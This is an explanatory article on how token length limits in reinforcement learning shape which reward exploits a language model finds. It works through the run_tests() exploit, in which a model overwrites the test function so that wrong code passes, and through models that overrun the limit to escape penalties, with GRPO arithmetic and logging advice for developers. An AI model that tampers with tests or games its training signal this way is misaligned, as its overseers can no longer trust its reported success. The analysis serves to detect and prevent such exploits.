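# How generation length limits affect which reward exploits a language model finds in reinforcement learning

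## Background: rollouts, rewards and the length limit

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it after a model has learned from a large body of text, mostly to improve the model's mathematics, programming and use of software tools. Training pushes the model towards whatever the scoring procedure measures, so the model can learn to exploit flaws in that procedure. Every training run also limits the length of each attempt. Engineers usually choose this limit based on memory and cost, but it also determines which attempts finish, and therefore which behaviour can earn a reward.

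A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time, each depending on the prompt and everything written so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal description, in which each token is an action and the rollout ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length, called the length limit. A rollout that reaches the limit before the model has finished is a cut-off rollout. The reward typically comes only at the end, as a single number for the whole text.

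Modern training produces too many rollouts for people to grade. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or more than five million in total. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two main kinds of automatic scoring. A program either compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or runs the model's code against test cases. Other developers use a second language model as a judge. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during training, but programs that check answers also have flaws that can be exploited.

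### An exploit in a coding task

The rest of the discussion uses a simple example from *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The model receives a LeetCode programming puzzle, such as finding the median of two sorted arrays. The prompt mentions in passing that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The training environment defines this function with the real test cases, but the model's code can define a function with the same name, and in Python the later definition replaces the earlier one. A model therefore gets full marks if it writes a wrong median function and then a run_tests() that does nothing.

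A reward exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the intended task. Using one is called reward hacking, whatever the model's reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms, including "specification gaming" and "reward tampering", and classes rewriting tests as an exploit of the environment rather than of a judge's preferences. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses a separate term, reward seeking, for a model that actively reasons about what will score well. Such a model may behave perfectly if it expects the grader to catch a cheat, and a model with no concept of a grader can still find a hack by accident.

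The same flaw can allow exploits of different lengths. Some of the model's replacement functions consisted of little more than "pass" or "return". Others hardcoded the answers to a few cases and then checked only those, or wrote incorrect test cases to match the incorrect solution. An invented test suite takes many more tokens than a do-nothing function, which takes only a handful. Whether an exploit fits within a length limit depends on its exploit length. This is the number of tokens the model needs to find the exploit, carry it out and finish its answer, including any reasoning that leads it to the idea.

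Before training had rewarded the exploit, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B used or attempted it at a base rate of 0.09% of rollouts, or about one in 1,100. By the end of training, the exploit was the model's usual behaviour.

### From a score to an update

The algorithm in that experiment, and in DeepSeek's, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of rollouts, and GRPO compares each one with its siblings. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

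advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the update. Some variants omit the division.

Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts, the group size in the coding experiment, for the median puzzle. A rollout earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Fifteen rollouts make an honest attempt but fail the tests, and one overwrites the tests so that they pass. The group's mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The rollout that overwrites the tests gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 rollouts had earned the reward, each of those eight would have received an advantage of only 1.

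The formula does not depend on how a rollout earned its reward, so an honest solution in place of the exploit would have received the same 3.9. A rare success is strongly reinforced in either case. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it increases the advantage on prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.

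If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents in several configurations, and in two of those configurations only 46.5% and 39.0% of groups contained both successes and failures. Because advantages depend on differences in reward within a group, an exploit gains nothing on a puzzle that the model already solves every time, and it gains most on puzzles where honest attempts fail.

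### Why runs have length limits

Rollouts are limited in length partly because of memory. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in the key–value cache, which grows in proportion to both the length of the text and the number of texts in progress. *KVSwap* (2025), a study of running models on small devices, reports that Qwen3-4B, the model in the coding example, occupies 7.5 gibibytes. Its cache needs another 9 gibibytes for four texts of 16,000 tokens each, or 54 for twelve texts of 32,000 tokens each. *Sparse-RL* (2026) describes how engineers must limit the number of simultaneous rollouts in reinforcement learning so that the longest ones do not exhaust the memory.

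Time is the other, and probably the one that engineers notice most. A model writes tokens in sequence, so a rollout of 16,000 tokens takes far longer than one of 1,000, and in the most common setup the model can't be updated until every rollout in the batch is done. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a model with 14 billion parameters and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Generating rollouts took about 70% of training time. Three quarters of the responses were no longer than 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, but the longest ran up to the limit, and the processors that had finished sat idle until those were done. *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tail in production data from DeepSeek-R1, where the longest output was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that the processors that update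 the model were idle for 49.5% of each step.

Even if a low limit cuts off only a few rollouts, those rollouts are not a random sample. They include the hardest honest solutions, and would include any exploit that the model reaches only after a long search. DeepSeek's run hints at how much a limit can hold back performance. When the developers doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both performance and response length jumped. That was one run without a comparison run at the old limit, and it concerned honest performance, not exploits.

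An agent is a model that acts through software tools. In each turn, it writes a command or a search query and receives the result. Its developers may cap the number of turns or tool calls as well as the number of tokens. Two recent search agents, *VSearcher* (2026) and *Long-MDR* (2026), had both kinds of cap.

| Training run | Limit on tokens | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training*, coding puzzles | 1,536 per rollout | single answer, no turns |
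| Gao and colleagues, mathematics, code and judged tasks | 16,000 per rollout | single answer, no turns |
| *VSearcher*, search agent | 28,000 new tokens | 30 tool calls; 2.5 hours |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning (R1-Zero) | 32,768, later 65,536 per rollout | single answer, no turns |
| *Long-MDR*, search agent | 128,000 of context | 25 turns, then 50, then 75 |
| Kang and colleagues, coding and terminal agents | 1,024 per turn | 300 turns |

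Limits on tokens, turns and context restrict different behavior. An agent that lists the files in a project, opens the test file, edits it and reruns the tests may write only a few hundred tokens but use four or more turns, so a tight limit on turns would prevent this exploit even when a token limit would allow it. A long chain of reasoning before a single command may exceed a token limit but use only one turn. A context limit usually also counts the text that tools return, so printing one large file can use up context even if the model writes very little. From here on, "length limit" means a maximum number of tokens per rollout unless the text names another kind. A length penalty is a separate term in the reward that lowers the score of longer rollouts, even when they finish well within the limit.

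### Discovery, amplification and expression

A report that a model "hacked more" under one length limit than another can mean several things, which we should distinguish before looking at any evidence.

Discovery is the first time that the model samples a rollout containing the exploit and receives the reward for it. GRPO can only reinforce text that the model has written, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that never appears in a rollout. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses this to argue that if a hack is very rare relative to the number of rollouts in a run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. A length limit can prevent discovery by cutting off a rollout before the exploit is complete.

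Amplification is the growth of an exploit from a rare event to a common one. Researchers often mark it by the onset, the training step at which the exploit rate passes a stated threshold, such as 10% of rollouts. An exploit can be easy to find but slow to spread, or the reverse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge and added a bonus whenever the output had a chosen irrelevant feature: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to reward hacking, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. The other two did not, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the feature in those tasks. The format exploit spread more slowly after its onset than the others did. When asked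 directly to produce the format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Wang and colleagues call the two properties discoverability and exploitability. They infer discoverability from the onset, but they count onset only once the feature is already widespread among high-scoring outputs, so their measure includes some amplification. Dating the discovery itself would require searching the training logs for the first rewarded exploit.

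Expression is whether the finished model shows the exploit when tested. It depends on the test budget, which is the amount of reasoning or number of steps the evaluator allows. *Long-MDR* allowed up to 75 turns by the end of training and reported benchmark scores at 50. If a model trained this way learned an exploit that takes 60 turns, an evaluation limited to 50 would miss it.

### Three views of what a limit does

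Short limits may suppress exploits, because finding an exploit takes exploration. The model has to detect that a grader exists, infer what it checks and perhaps try a few things that fail, all of which uses tokens. If so, raising the limit should lead the model to find exploits earlier and allow more elaborate ones. This explanation is most plausible for agents, which may have to search for the test file. It applies much less to the run_tests() case, where the prompt names the function and the model learned the exploit under a 1,536-token limit with its separate reasoning mode switched off.

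The opposite view is that short limits favour exploits that take little computation, because honest solutions no longer fit. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that optimisation drives models into the blind spots of a scoring procedure because high reward takes less computation there. They do not measure computation in tokens, and an exploit that takes little computation need not be short, but when it is short, the arithmetic of GRPO supports this view. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, eight solve the puzzle honestly, one overwrites the tests and seven fail. The exploit's advantage is about 0.9. If the limit is then lowered until all eight honest solutions are cut off, and the training code scores cut-off rollouts as failures, the exploit is the only success left and its advantage rises to 3.9. If this view is right, tightening a limit will increase short exploits, mainly on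 tasks whose honest solutions are long.

The remaining view is that the limit matters much less than what the model was already inclined to do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across single-turn and multi-turn training and various mixes of exploits and algorithm settings, models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Meinke thinks current models tend to be reward seekers anyway. If so, many would start training already disposed to look for what the grader rewards. If inclination matters most, exploit rates should differ far more between models and between prompts than between length limits.

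## Find out what the training code does with a cut-off rollout

Two developers can train with the same 4,000-token limit and still give their models different training signals, because their training code may handle cut-off rollouts differently. The options range from penalizing the unfinished text to letting the model finish it later. This choice can determine whether training reinforces or discourages an exploit.

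In this example, the coding task has a limit of 4,000 tokens and a group of eight rollouts. Three solve the puzzle honestly and four fail. In the eighth, the model reasons at length about how the tests run and then starts to write a run_tests() function that does nothing. This rollout would pass if it finished, but it needs 5,000 tokens. A pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For simplicity, the advantage here is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the limit were high enough for the exploit to finish, four of the eight rollouts would pass, the mean reward would be 0.5, and the exploit would get an advantage of +0.5, the same as each honest solution.

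### Scoring the unfinished text as a failure

The simplest training code has no special rule for cut-off rollouts. It scores whatever text exists, finds no complete answer and gives the lowest reward. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, lists a punitive reward for cut-off rollouts as its default. In the example, the group mean falls to 3/8 and the exploit's advantage becomes −0.375. The update discourages every token in that rollout, including the early reasoning about how the tests run, so training can work against a long exploit before any complete version has earned a reward.

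Penalizing cut-off responses makes the reward noisy, according to *DAPO*, because the model may reason soundly and still be penalized purely for length. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters under a limit of 3,072 tokens, chosen to save computation. The limit cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training, but that share fell quickly and stayed low, even though the reward included no length penalty. The researchers note that the limit may implicitly select against very long responses, since the checker can't reliably reward a partial solution, however useful it is. The falling share doesn't show whether the model learned to write the same solutions more briefly or stopped producing solutions that need more tokens.

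Short exploits can benefit from this rule. In the earlier group of 16, the short exploit's normalised advantage reached 3.9 because the code scored the eight cut-off honest solutions as failures. If the code instead removes them from the group, it compares the exploit with only the seven remaining failures, and the exploit's advantage is about 2.6. This avoids penalising the honest solutions, but the exploit's advantage is still higher than if they had finished and been rewarded.

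Dynamic sampling, another feature of *DAPO*, may add to this. The code discards any prompt whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If a puzzle's honest solutions never fit within the limit and the code scores them all as failures, the puzzle normally drops out of training. It stays in only when some rollout passes, and that rollout is likely to be a short exploit or a lucky guess. This follows from the algorithm and would be easy to check in a training log.

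### Dropping the rollout from the update

Overlong filtering, also from *DAPO*, gives a cut-off rollout no weight in the update. Training then neither encourages nor discourages exploits or honest solutions that run past the length limit.

Code that "drops" a cut-off rollout may still count its reward in the group mean, or it may leave it out. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, then sets the advantages of selected cut-off rollouts to zero. In the group of eight, the exploit's reward of 0 still lowers the mean to 3/8, so each honest solution gets +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. If the code removes the exploit before computing the mean, the remaining seven have a mean of 3/7, and the advantages are +0.571 and −0.429. This small difference affects whether training pushes the model to finish at all,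 as discussed below.

Filtering matters most for an exploit whose length is close to the limit. Suppose the exploit finishes in half of the groups and runs over in the other half, with everything else unchanged. If the code scores unfinished text as a failure, the exploit's average advantage is (0.5 − 0.375) ÷ 2, or about +0.06. With filtering it is 0.5 ÷ 2, or +0.25, because the exploit is no longer penalized when it runs over. Training would therefore reinforce it about four times as strongly. Honest solutions near the limit gain in the same way, which is why developers use filtering.

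The effect of filtering on honest performance seems to depend on the limit. In *DAPO*, adding filtering to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared several limits on 8-billion-parameter models and found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. Many of the rollouts cut off at 8,000 tokens contained reasoning that was merely long, but more of those cut off at 20,000 were repeating themselves without end, so filtering them helped less.

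Li and colleagues' code exempts a cut-off rollout from punishment only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and even then only with a set probability. The token comparison catches simple loops. In their coding experiments, training was more stable with this partial exemption than when every cut-off rollout was exempt or none was. The comparison doesn't distinguish a long exploit from a long legitimate solution, so either can be exempted.

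### Penalising length just below the limit

*DAPO* also proposes soft overlong punishment, a length penalty that applies only near the limit. The maximum was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty began at 16,384. For a rollout of L tokens, the code adds the following term to the reward for correctness:

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) ÷ 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is greater than 20,480

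A rollout of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point. *DAPO* scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that ends exactly at the maximum length gets 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. Copying the penalty into a system that scores answers 1 and 0 changes the incentive, because a correct answer at the maximum length then gets 0, the same as a short wrong answer.

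A long exploit that finishes inside the penalty zone still earns a positive advantage in the group of eight, though a smaller one. An exploit that runs past the maximum does worse than under plain failure scoring, because it loses one point for the missing answer and another for length. The graded penalty also trains the model to shorten an exploit that already works. If some versions end at 17,000 tokens and others at 20,000, the shorter ones score higher, and GRPO makes them more common. A hard limit doesn't favor shorter rollouts among those that finish.

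### Letting the model finish

The training code can also stop the reasoning at a set point, insert an instruction to answer now, and reserve tokens for the answer. Or it can save the unfinished rollout and continue it in a later training step. The consequences described here are inferences from how these methods work, not measurements of exploits.

Forcing an answer when the reasoning is cut off helps exploits that are contained entirely in the final answer. Once the model has thought of replacing run_tests(), it can write the function in a handful of tokens, and the rollout still gets the +0.5 reward. An exploit that needs several more actions, such as finding and editing a test file, can't be completed this way. Forcing an answer may also encourage short exploits, because a model interrupted halfway through an honest solution has little to submit but always has room to write a do-nothing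 function.

If the training code resumes a cut-off rollout, the model can still earn reward for a long exploit. The reward comes some steps later than it would for a short one, and an older version of the model wrote part of the text, which the algorithm may have to correct for. The total length across all segments then limits how long an exploit can be. A configuration file may list a limit of 4,000 tokens per segment, while the model can write 16,000 in total.

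The table shows the advantages in the group of eight. The soft punishment figures use *DAPO*'s rewards and penalties divided by two, so that a pass and a failure differ by 1, as in the other rows.

| What happens to the exploit | Exploit | Each honest pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes, at once or after resuming | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The code scores it as a failure | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
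| The code drops it after computing the mean | no update | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| The code drops it before computing the mean | no update | +0.571 | −0.429 |
| It finishes halfway through the soft penalty zone | +0.281 | +0.531 | −0.469 |
| It runs past the maximum under soft punishment | −0.813 | +0.688 | −0.313 |

### Whether a model can escape blame by overrunning

If training penalizes wrong answers but not unfinished ones, a model that is going to fail does better by never finishing. Filtering out cut-off rollouts creates this incentive, and in at least one experiment the result was severe.

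Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied it in PPO, or proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO. PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the advantage measures how far a rollout beats the prediction. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 open-ended coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, in three ways:

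- With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- With cut-off rollouts removed from the updates of both the model and the critic, the average reward of finished rollouts rose, but the share of rollouts that ran over the limit approached 100%. Overall reward stayed low.
- With cut-off rollouts removed from the model's updates only, overall reward was highest and fewer rollouts ran over, although there was still a spike in overruns near step 160.

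Their explanation is that filtering both networks changes what training maximises. The critic learns the average reward of finished rollouts, and the update then follows the gradient of

expected reward given that the rollout finishes = (expected reward from finished rollouts) ÷ (probability of finishing)

A model can raise its pass rate among finished rollouts without solving anything new. Suppose that of 100 rollouts, 30 pass, 60 finish and fail, and 10 run over the length limit. The pass rate among finished rollouts is 33%. If 40 of the failures become overruns, that rate rises to 60%, though the model still solves only 30 in 100. No update rewards overrunning directly, but the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to one, so making finished failures less likely shifts probability to other rollouts, including those that never end.

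GRPO uses the group mean as a baseline in place of a critic, so the two ways of dropping a rollout roughly correspond to the two kinds of filtering. If the code drops the exploit before computing the mean, the advantages of the seven finished rollouts add up to zero, so there is no overall push towards finishing. If the code drops it afterwards, they add up to +0.375, which favours finishing. By analogy with the reasoning in *EasyPPO*, this suggests that a developer who wants filtering should compute the mean before dropping cut-off rollouts.

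Computing the mean first probably isn't a complete fix. Li and colleagues did this, and the more cut-off rollouts they exempted, the faster responses grew and the closer their final length came to the limit. Exempting 30% of the eligible rollouts produced about as much growth as exempting all of them. In *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on an arithmetic game wrote its longest responses with overlong filtering and its shortest with soft punishment. The researchers think the missing penalty is the likely reason for the long responses.

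The results in *Part I* are more mixed. With filtering, responses became longer under the 20,000-token limit but shorter under the 8,000-token one, and a smaller proportion of cut-off rollouts were stuck in repetition. Filtering therefore risks teaching a model to avoid penalties by running past the limit, but it doesn't always do so. All of these experiments used ordinary mathematics, puzzles or code. They show how filtering affects length and completion, but its effect on exploits has to be inferred from the update rule.

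Overrunning the length limit to avoid a penalty is also a borderline case of a reward exploit. The model benefits from a flaw in the training procedure without doing the task, but the scoring procedure gives it no reward, so a search for suspiciously high-scoring rollouts wouldn't find this behavior.

### How the loss weights long and short rollouts

The advantage belongs to the whole rollout, but the update acts on individual tokens. The code therefore has to decide how to spread the advantage over the tokens, and this decision also depends on length. Let A be a rollout's advantage, L its length in tokens and G the number of rollouts in the group. Leaving aside the limits that these algorithms place on the size of each change, the weight on each token is:

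| Method | Weight on each token |
|---|---|
| GRPO | A ÷ (G × L) |
| *DAPO* | A ÷ (total tokens in the group) |
| Dr. GRPO | A ÷ (G × a constant) |

The original GRPO gives every rollout the same total weight for a given advantage, so each token in a short rollout counts for more. If an exploit rollout of 200 tokens and an honest solution of 2,000 tokens both have an advantage of +0.5, each token of the exploit gets ten times as much weight. The few tokens that define the replacement function matter most, and they get more weight when the rollout contains little other text.

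The effect reverses for failures. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO punishes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so it favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. A cut-off rollout has the maximum length, so if the code scores it as a failure, GRPO punishes each of its tokens less than those of any shorter failure with the same advantage. At 4,000 tokens, each token of the cut-off exploit is punished a tenth as much as each token of a 400-token failure. The −0.375 in the worked example therefore overstates how strongly plain GRPO discourages the individual steps of the long exploit.

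Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length and does not divide by the standard deviation. In their test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter.

*DAPO* instead divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. Tokens with the same advantage then have the same weight, so longer rollouts have more total influence. If the other seven rollouts average 1,000 tokens, a cut-off rollout of 4,000 tokens gets 36% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in GRPO. Whether the code punishes or drops that rollout therefore matters more under *DAPO*'s loss.

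These corrections can make updates noisier. He and colleagues show that the noise in an update grows with response length, and that GRPO's division by length dampens it. With the rest of the setup held the same, their 3-billion-parameter model reached 81.1% accuracy on the arithmetic game with GRPO's weighting, 80.0% with *DAPO*'s and 78.1% with Dr. GRPO's.

Liu and colleagues suggest the length limit as one option for the constant that Dr. GRPO divides by. With that choice, doubling the limit halves the weight on every token, so two runs meant to differ only in their limit also differ in the size of their raw updates. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which cancels much of this difference, but keeping the constant fixed across runs avoids the problem.

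An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show which weighting a run used. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including those in trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. Libraries change, so the only safe check is to read the loss function in the version that ran.

### What to log

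The most useful number is the share of rollouts that the limit cuts off at each training step. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, chose a limit of 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start. That is a sensible starting rule, but the share can change a lot during training. It fell in *PAEC* and rose to nearly 100% in *EasyPPO*. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, the share rose above 10% several times under an 8,000-token limit and settled at around 10% by step 300. By then rewards had stopped improving, and the developers raised the limit to 12,000.

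The log should also record the share of cut-off rollouts for each prompt, and the number of groups in which every advantage is zero, because an overall average of 10% doesn't show how the cut-offs are distributed. If the limit cuts off one rollout in ten on every prompt, most groups still contain a useful comparison. But if it cuts off all or nearly all rollouts on a tenth of the prompts, the model learns nothing from those tasks, or learns only from the occasional exploit short enough to finish within the limit.

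*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, with a reward for being close to that length and a cap of 256 tokens. Within the first 1% of a pass through the data, the model began filling the whole cap with random numbers. All eight completions in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero. That left no training signal, and the model stopped improving. The post calls this reward hacking, but the model hadn't found an exploit, since 256 characters of digits would score −236 and a perfect summary scores 0. A log of completion lengths would have shown the problem immediately, because every rollout was exactly at the cap.

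Breaking the share down by outcome is harder, because cut-off rollouts don't have outcomes yet. The practical solution is to save a random sample of them, let the same version of the model continue them under a much higher limit, and classify the results as honest passes, exploits, failures or endless repetition. If many are exploits, the limit is preventing exploits that would be rewarded under a higher one. If many are honest passes, the limit is removing successes that would otherwise make the rewards for short exploits stand out less.

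Exploit rates need a similar split between finished and cut-off rollouts. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning discourages a particular marker word in a model's reasoning or only the long responses that contain it. About a fifth of responses were still reaching the 8,192-token limit, so the researchers decided, before any reinforcement learning, to measure the word's frequency among finished responses only. They concluded that training penalised the word itself, not just length. It is worth recording the exploit rate among both finished rollouts and all rollouts, because a run like the one in *EasyPPO* can appear to improve steadily on finished rollouts while almost none finish.

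## Estimate whether an exploit fits and how soon it will be sampled

A tight limit can keep out an exploit only if the model rarely completes that exploit within it. A developer can estimate this in advance from two numbers. One is the base rate q, the share of rollouts that would contain the exploit if nothing cut them off. The other is F(T), the share of those exploit rollouts that finish within a limit of T tokens. Then:

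rate under the limit = q × F(T)

chance of at least one in N rollouts = 1 − (1 − q × F(T))^N

The run_tests() exploit has a base rate of 0.09%. With 256 rollouts per training step, if every exploit rollout fits within the length limit, a run samples an average of 0.23 per step, or one about every four steps, and has a 95% chance of sampling at least one by step 13. If only a tenth fit, it samples one about every 43 steps and takes 130 steps to reach a 95% chance. A run of 300 steps would still almost certainly sample the exploit. The limit would have to cut off about 99% of exploit rollouts for the run to have an even chance of never sampling one in 300 steps.

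One set of rollouts is enough to estimate F(T) for every limit. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model has no information about it, so a rollout under a 4,000-token limit is just the first 4,000 tokens of a rollout that could have run longer. The developer can sample under a generous limit, pick out the exploits and count how many end before each candidate limit. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on honest solutions to math problems, in which rollouts were cut from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000 and checked again. About 29% of the previously correct responses failed, mostly because they had lost the final answer or the last few steps. For honest solutions in that setup, F(4,000) was therefore about 71% of F(8,000).

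A base rate measured under a limit already includes the effect of that limit. Multiplying it by F(new limit) ÷ F(old limit) predicts the rate under a new limit. This fails if the old limit cut off every exploit, because the measured rate is then zero.

### Which exploit takes off first

A complete exploit also has to fool the grader, so its acceptance rate matters too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how well acceptance and sampling rates predict reward hacking. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a second language model to judge whether its answers matched the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The original model almost never wrote anything like this, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 such patterns at controlled rates. For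 each pattern they then calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

exposure = rollouts per step × rate at which the model writes the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure rose first. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern correctly in six of these runs, and writing rate alone in two. The time to onset, defined here as a lasting rise of five percentage points, was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

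A length limit would multiply exposure by F(T). The experiment doesn't test that factor, because every run had a limit of 1,536 tokens and most of the patterns were only a few words long. It does support multiplying the other factors. It also shows that a pattern can be discovered long before it takes off, since the model was rewarded for a pattern in 234 to 804 responses before that happened. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. Those thresholds don't apply to other setups, and the run_tests() exploit became the model's usual behaviour after starting with an exposure of at most 0.23.

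*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives another reason not to use the base rate to predict when onset will occur. They recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode tasks, most with the run_tests() flaw, and defined onset as the first step at which half of all rollouts hacked. Models with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach onset, and the same initial model reached it at very different times depending on the order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. These results are compatible with the judge experiment, which compared patterns competing within a single run. The formula seems better at ranking exploits in one run than at comparing runs with different settings. Deng and colleagues kept the length limit at 1,536 tokens, so their data can't show the effect of changing it.

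Not seeing an exploit before training is weak evidence that the model won't find it during training. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern absent from 4,000 samples could still occur in up to 0.075% of outputs, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would appear about once every five training steps with 256 rollouts per step. To estimate rates too low to count, EleutherAI used importance sampling. It elicited the exploit by starting the model off with suitable reasoning, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that reasoning by itself. The estimates predicted when a model was on track to learn an exploit, though in a scenario that the researchers call unrealistic.

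### How a limit changes the mix of rewarded rollouts

Tightening a limit removes long exploits, but it also removes honest solutions that compete with short ones. The following example uses invented numbers. Without a limit, the model's rollouts include:

- a short exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, which fits under any of the limits considered
- a long exploit in 0.5% of rollouts, of which 0%, 20% and 95% fit within 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens
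- an honest success in 20% of rollouts, of which 5%, 60% and 98% fit within the same limits

Assume that the grader accepts everything on this list if it finishes, and nothing else.

| Per 10,000 rollouts | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exploits rewarded | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long exploits rewarded | 0 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Honest successes rewarded | 100 | 1,200 | 1,960 |
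| Short exploit's share of rewards | 9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Long exploit's share of rewards | 0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The model finds the short exploit equally quickly under all three limits. But under the tightest limit, one in 11 rewards comes from the exploit, because few honest solutions finish within it. The results for the long exploit match the argument for short limits.

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens makes exploits almost six times as common among all rollouts but reduces their combined share of rewarded rollouts from 9% to about 3%, so which limit looks safer depends on the measure. Their share of rewarded rollouts is lowest at 4,000 tokens, at 1.6%, so raising the limit can either reduce or increase it.

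Tests of trained agents show a similar effect when honest work gets harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares standard tasks with hard variants that have more steps, larger data and tighter budgets but the same opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates rose in every model, including models that had never cheated on the standard tasks. The hard variants change several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. It also covers what models do when tested rather than what they learn in training.

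### Why a lone success counts for so much

The mix matters because GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, as in the median puzzle. The general formula shows by how much. Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group pass and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The advantage of each passing rollout is therefore

(1 − k/G) ÷ (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

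For a lone success in a group of 16 this is √15, the 3.9 of the earlier example.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess can also receive this weight. On a question with four options, guessing alone would produce about four correct answers in a group of 16. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than chance, yet that answer gets the full 3.9. GRPO's clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, but it doesn't cap the advantage.

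Suppose that in the invented example, all prompts have the same rates and the training code scores cut-off rollouts as failures. When the short exploit appears in a group of 16, the chance that it is the only success is 85% under the 1,000-token limit, 14% under 4,000 and 3% under 16,000. Its average advantage under those limits is about 3.7, 2.4 and 1.9. The 1,000-token limit doesn't change how often the model samples the short exploit, but training reinforces each sample about twice as strongly as it does under the 16,000-token limit.

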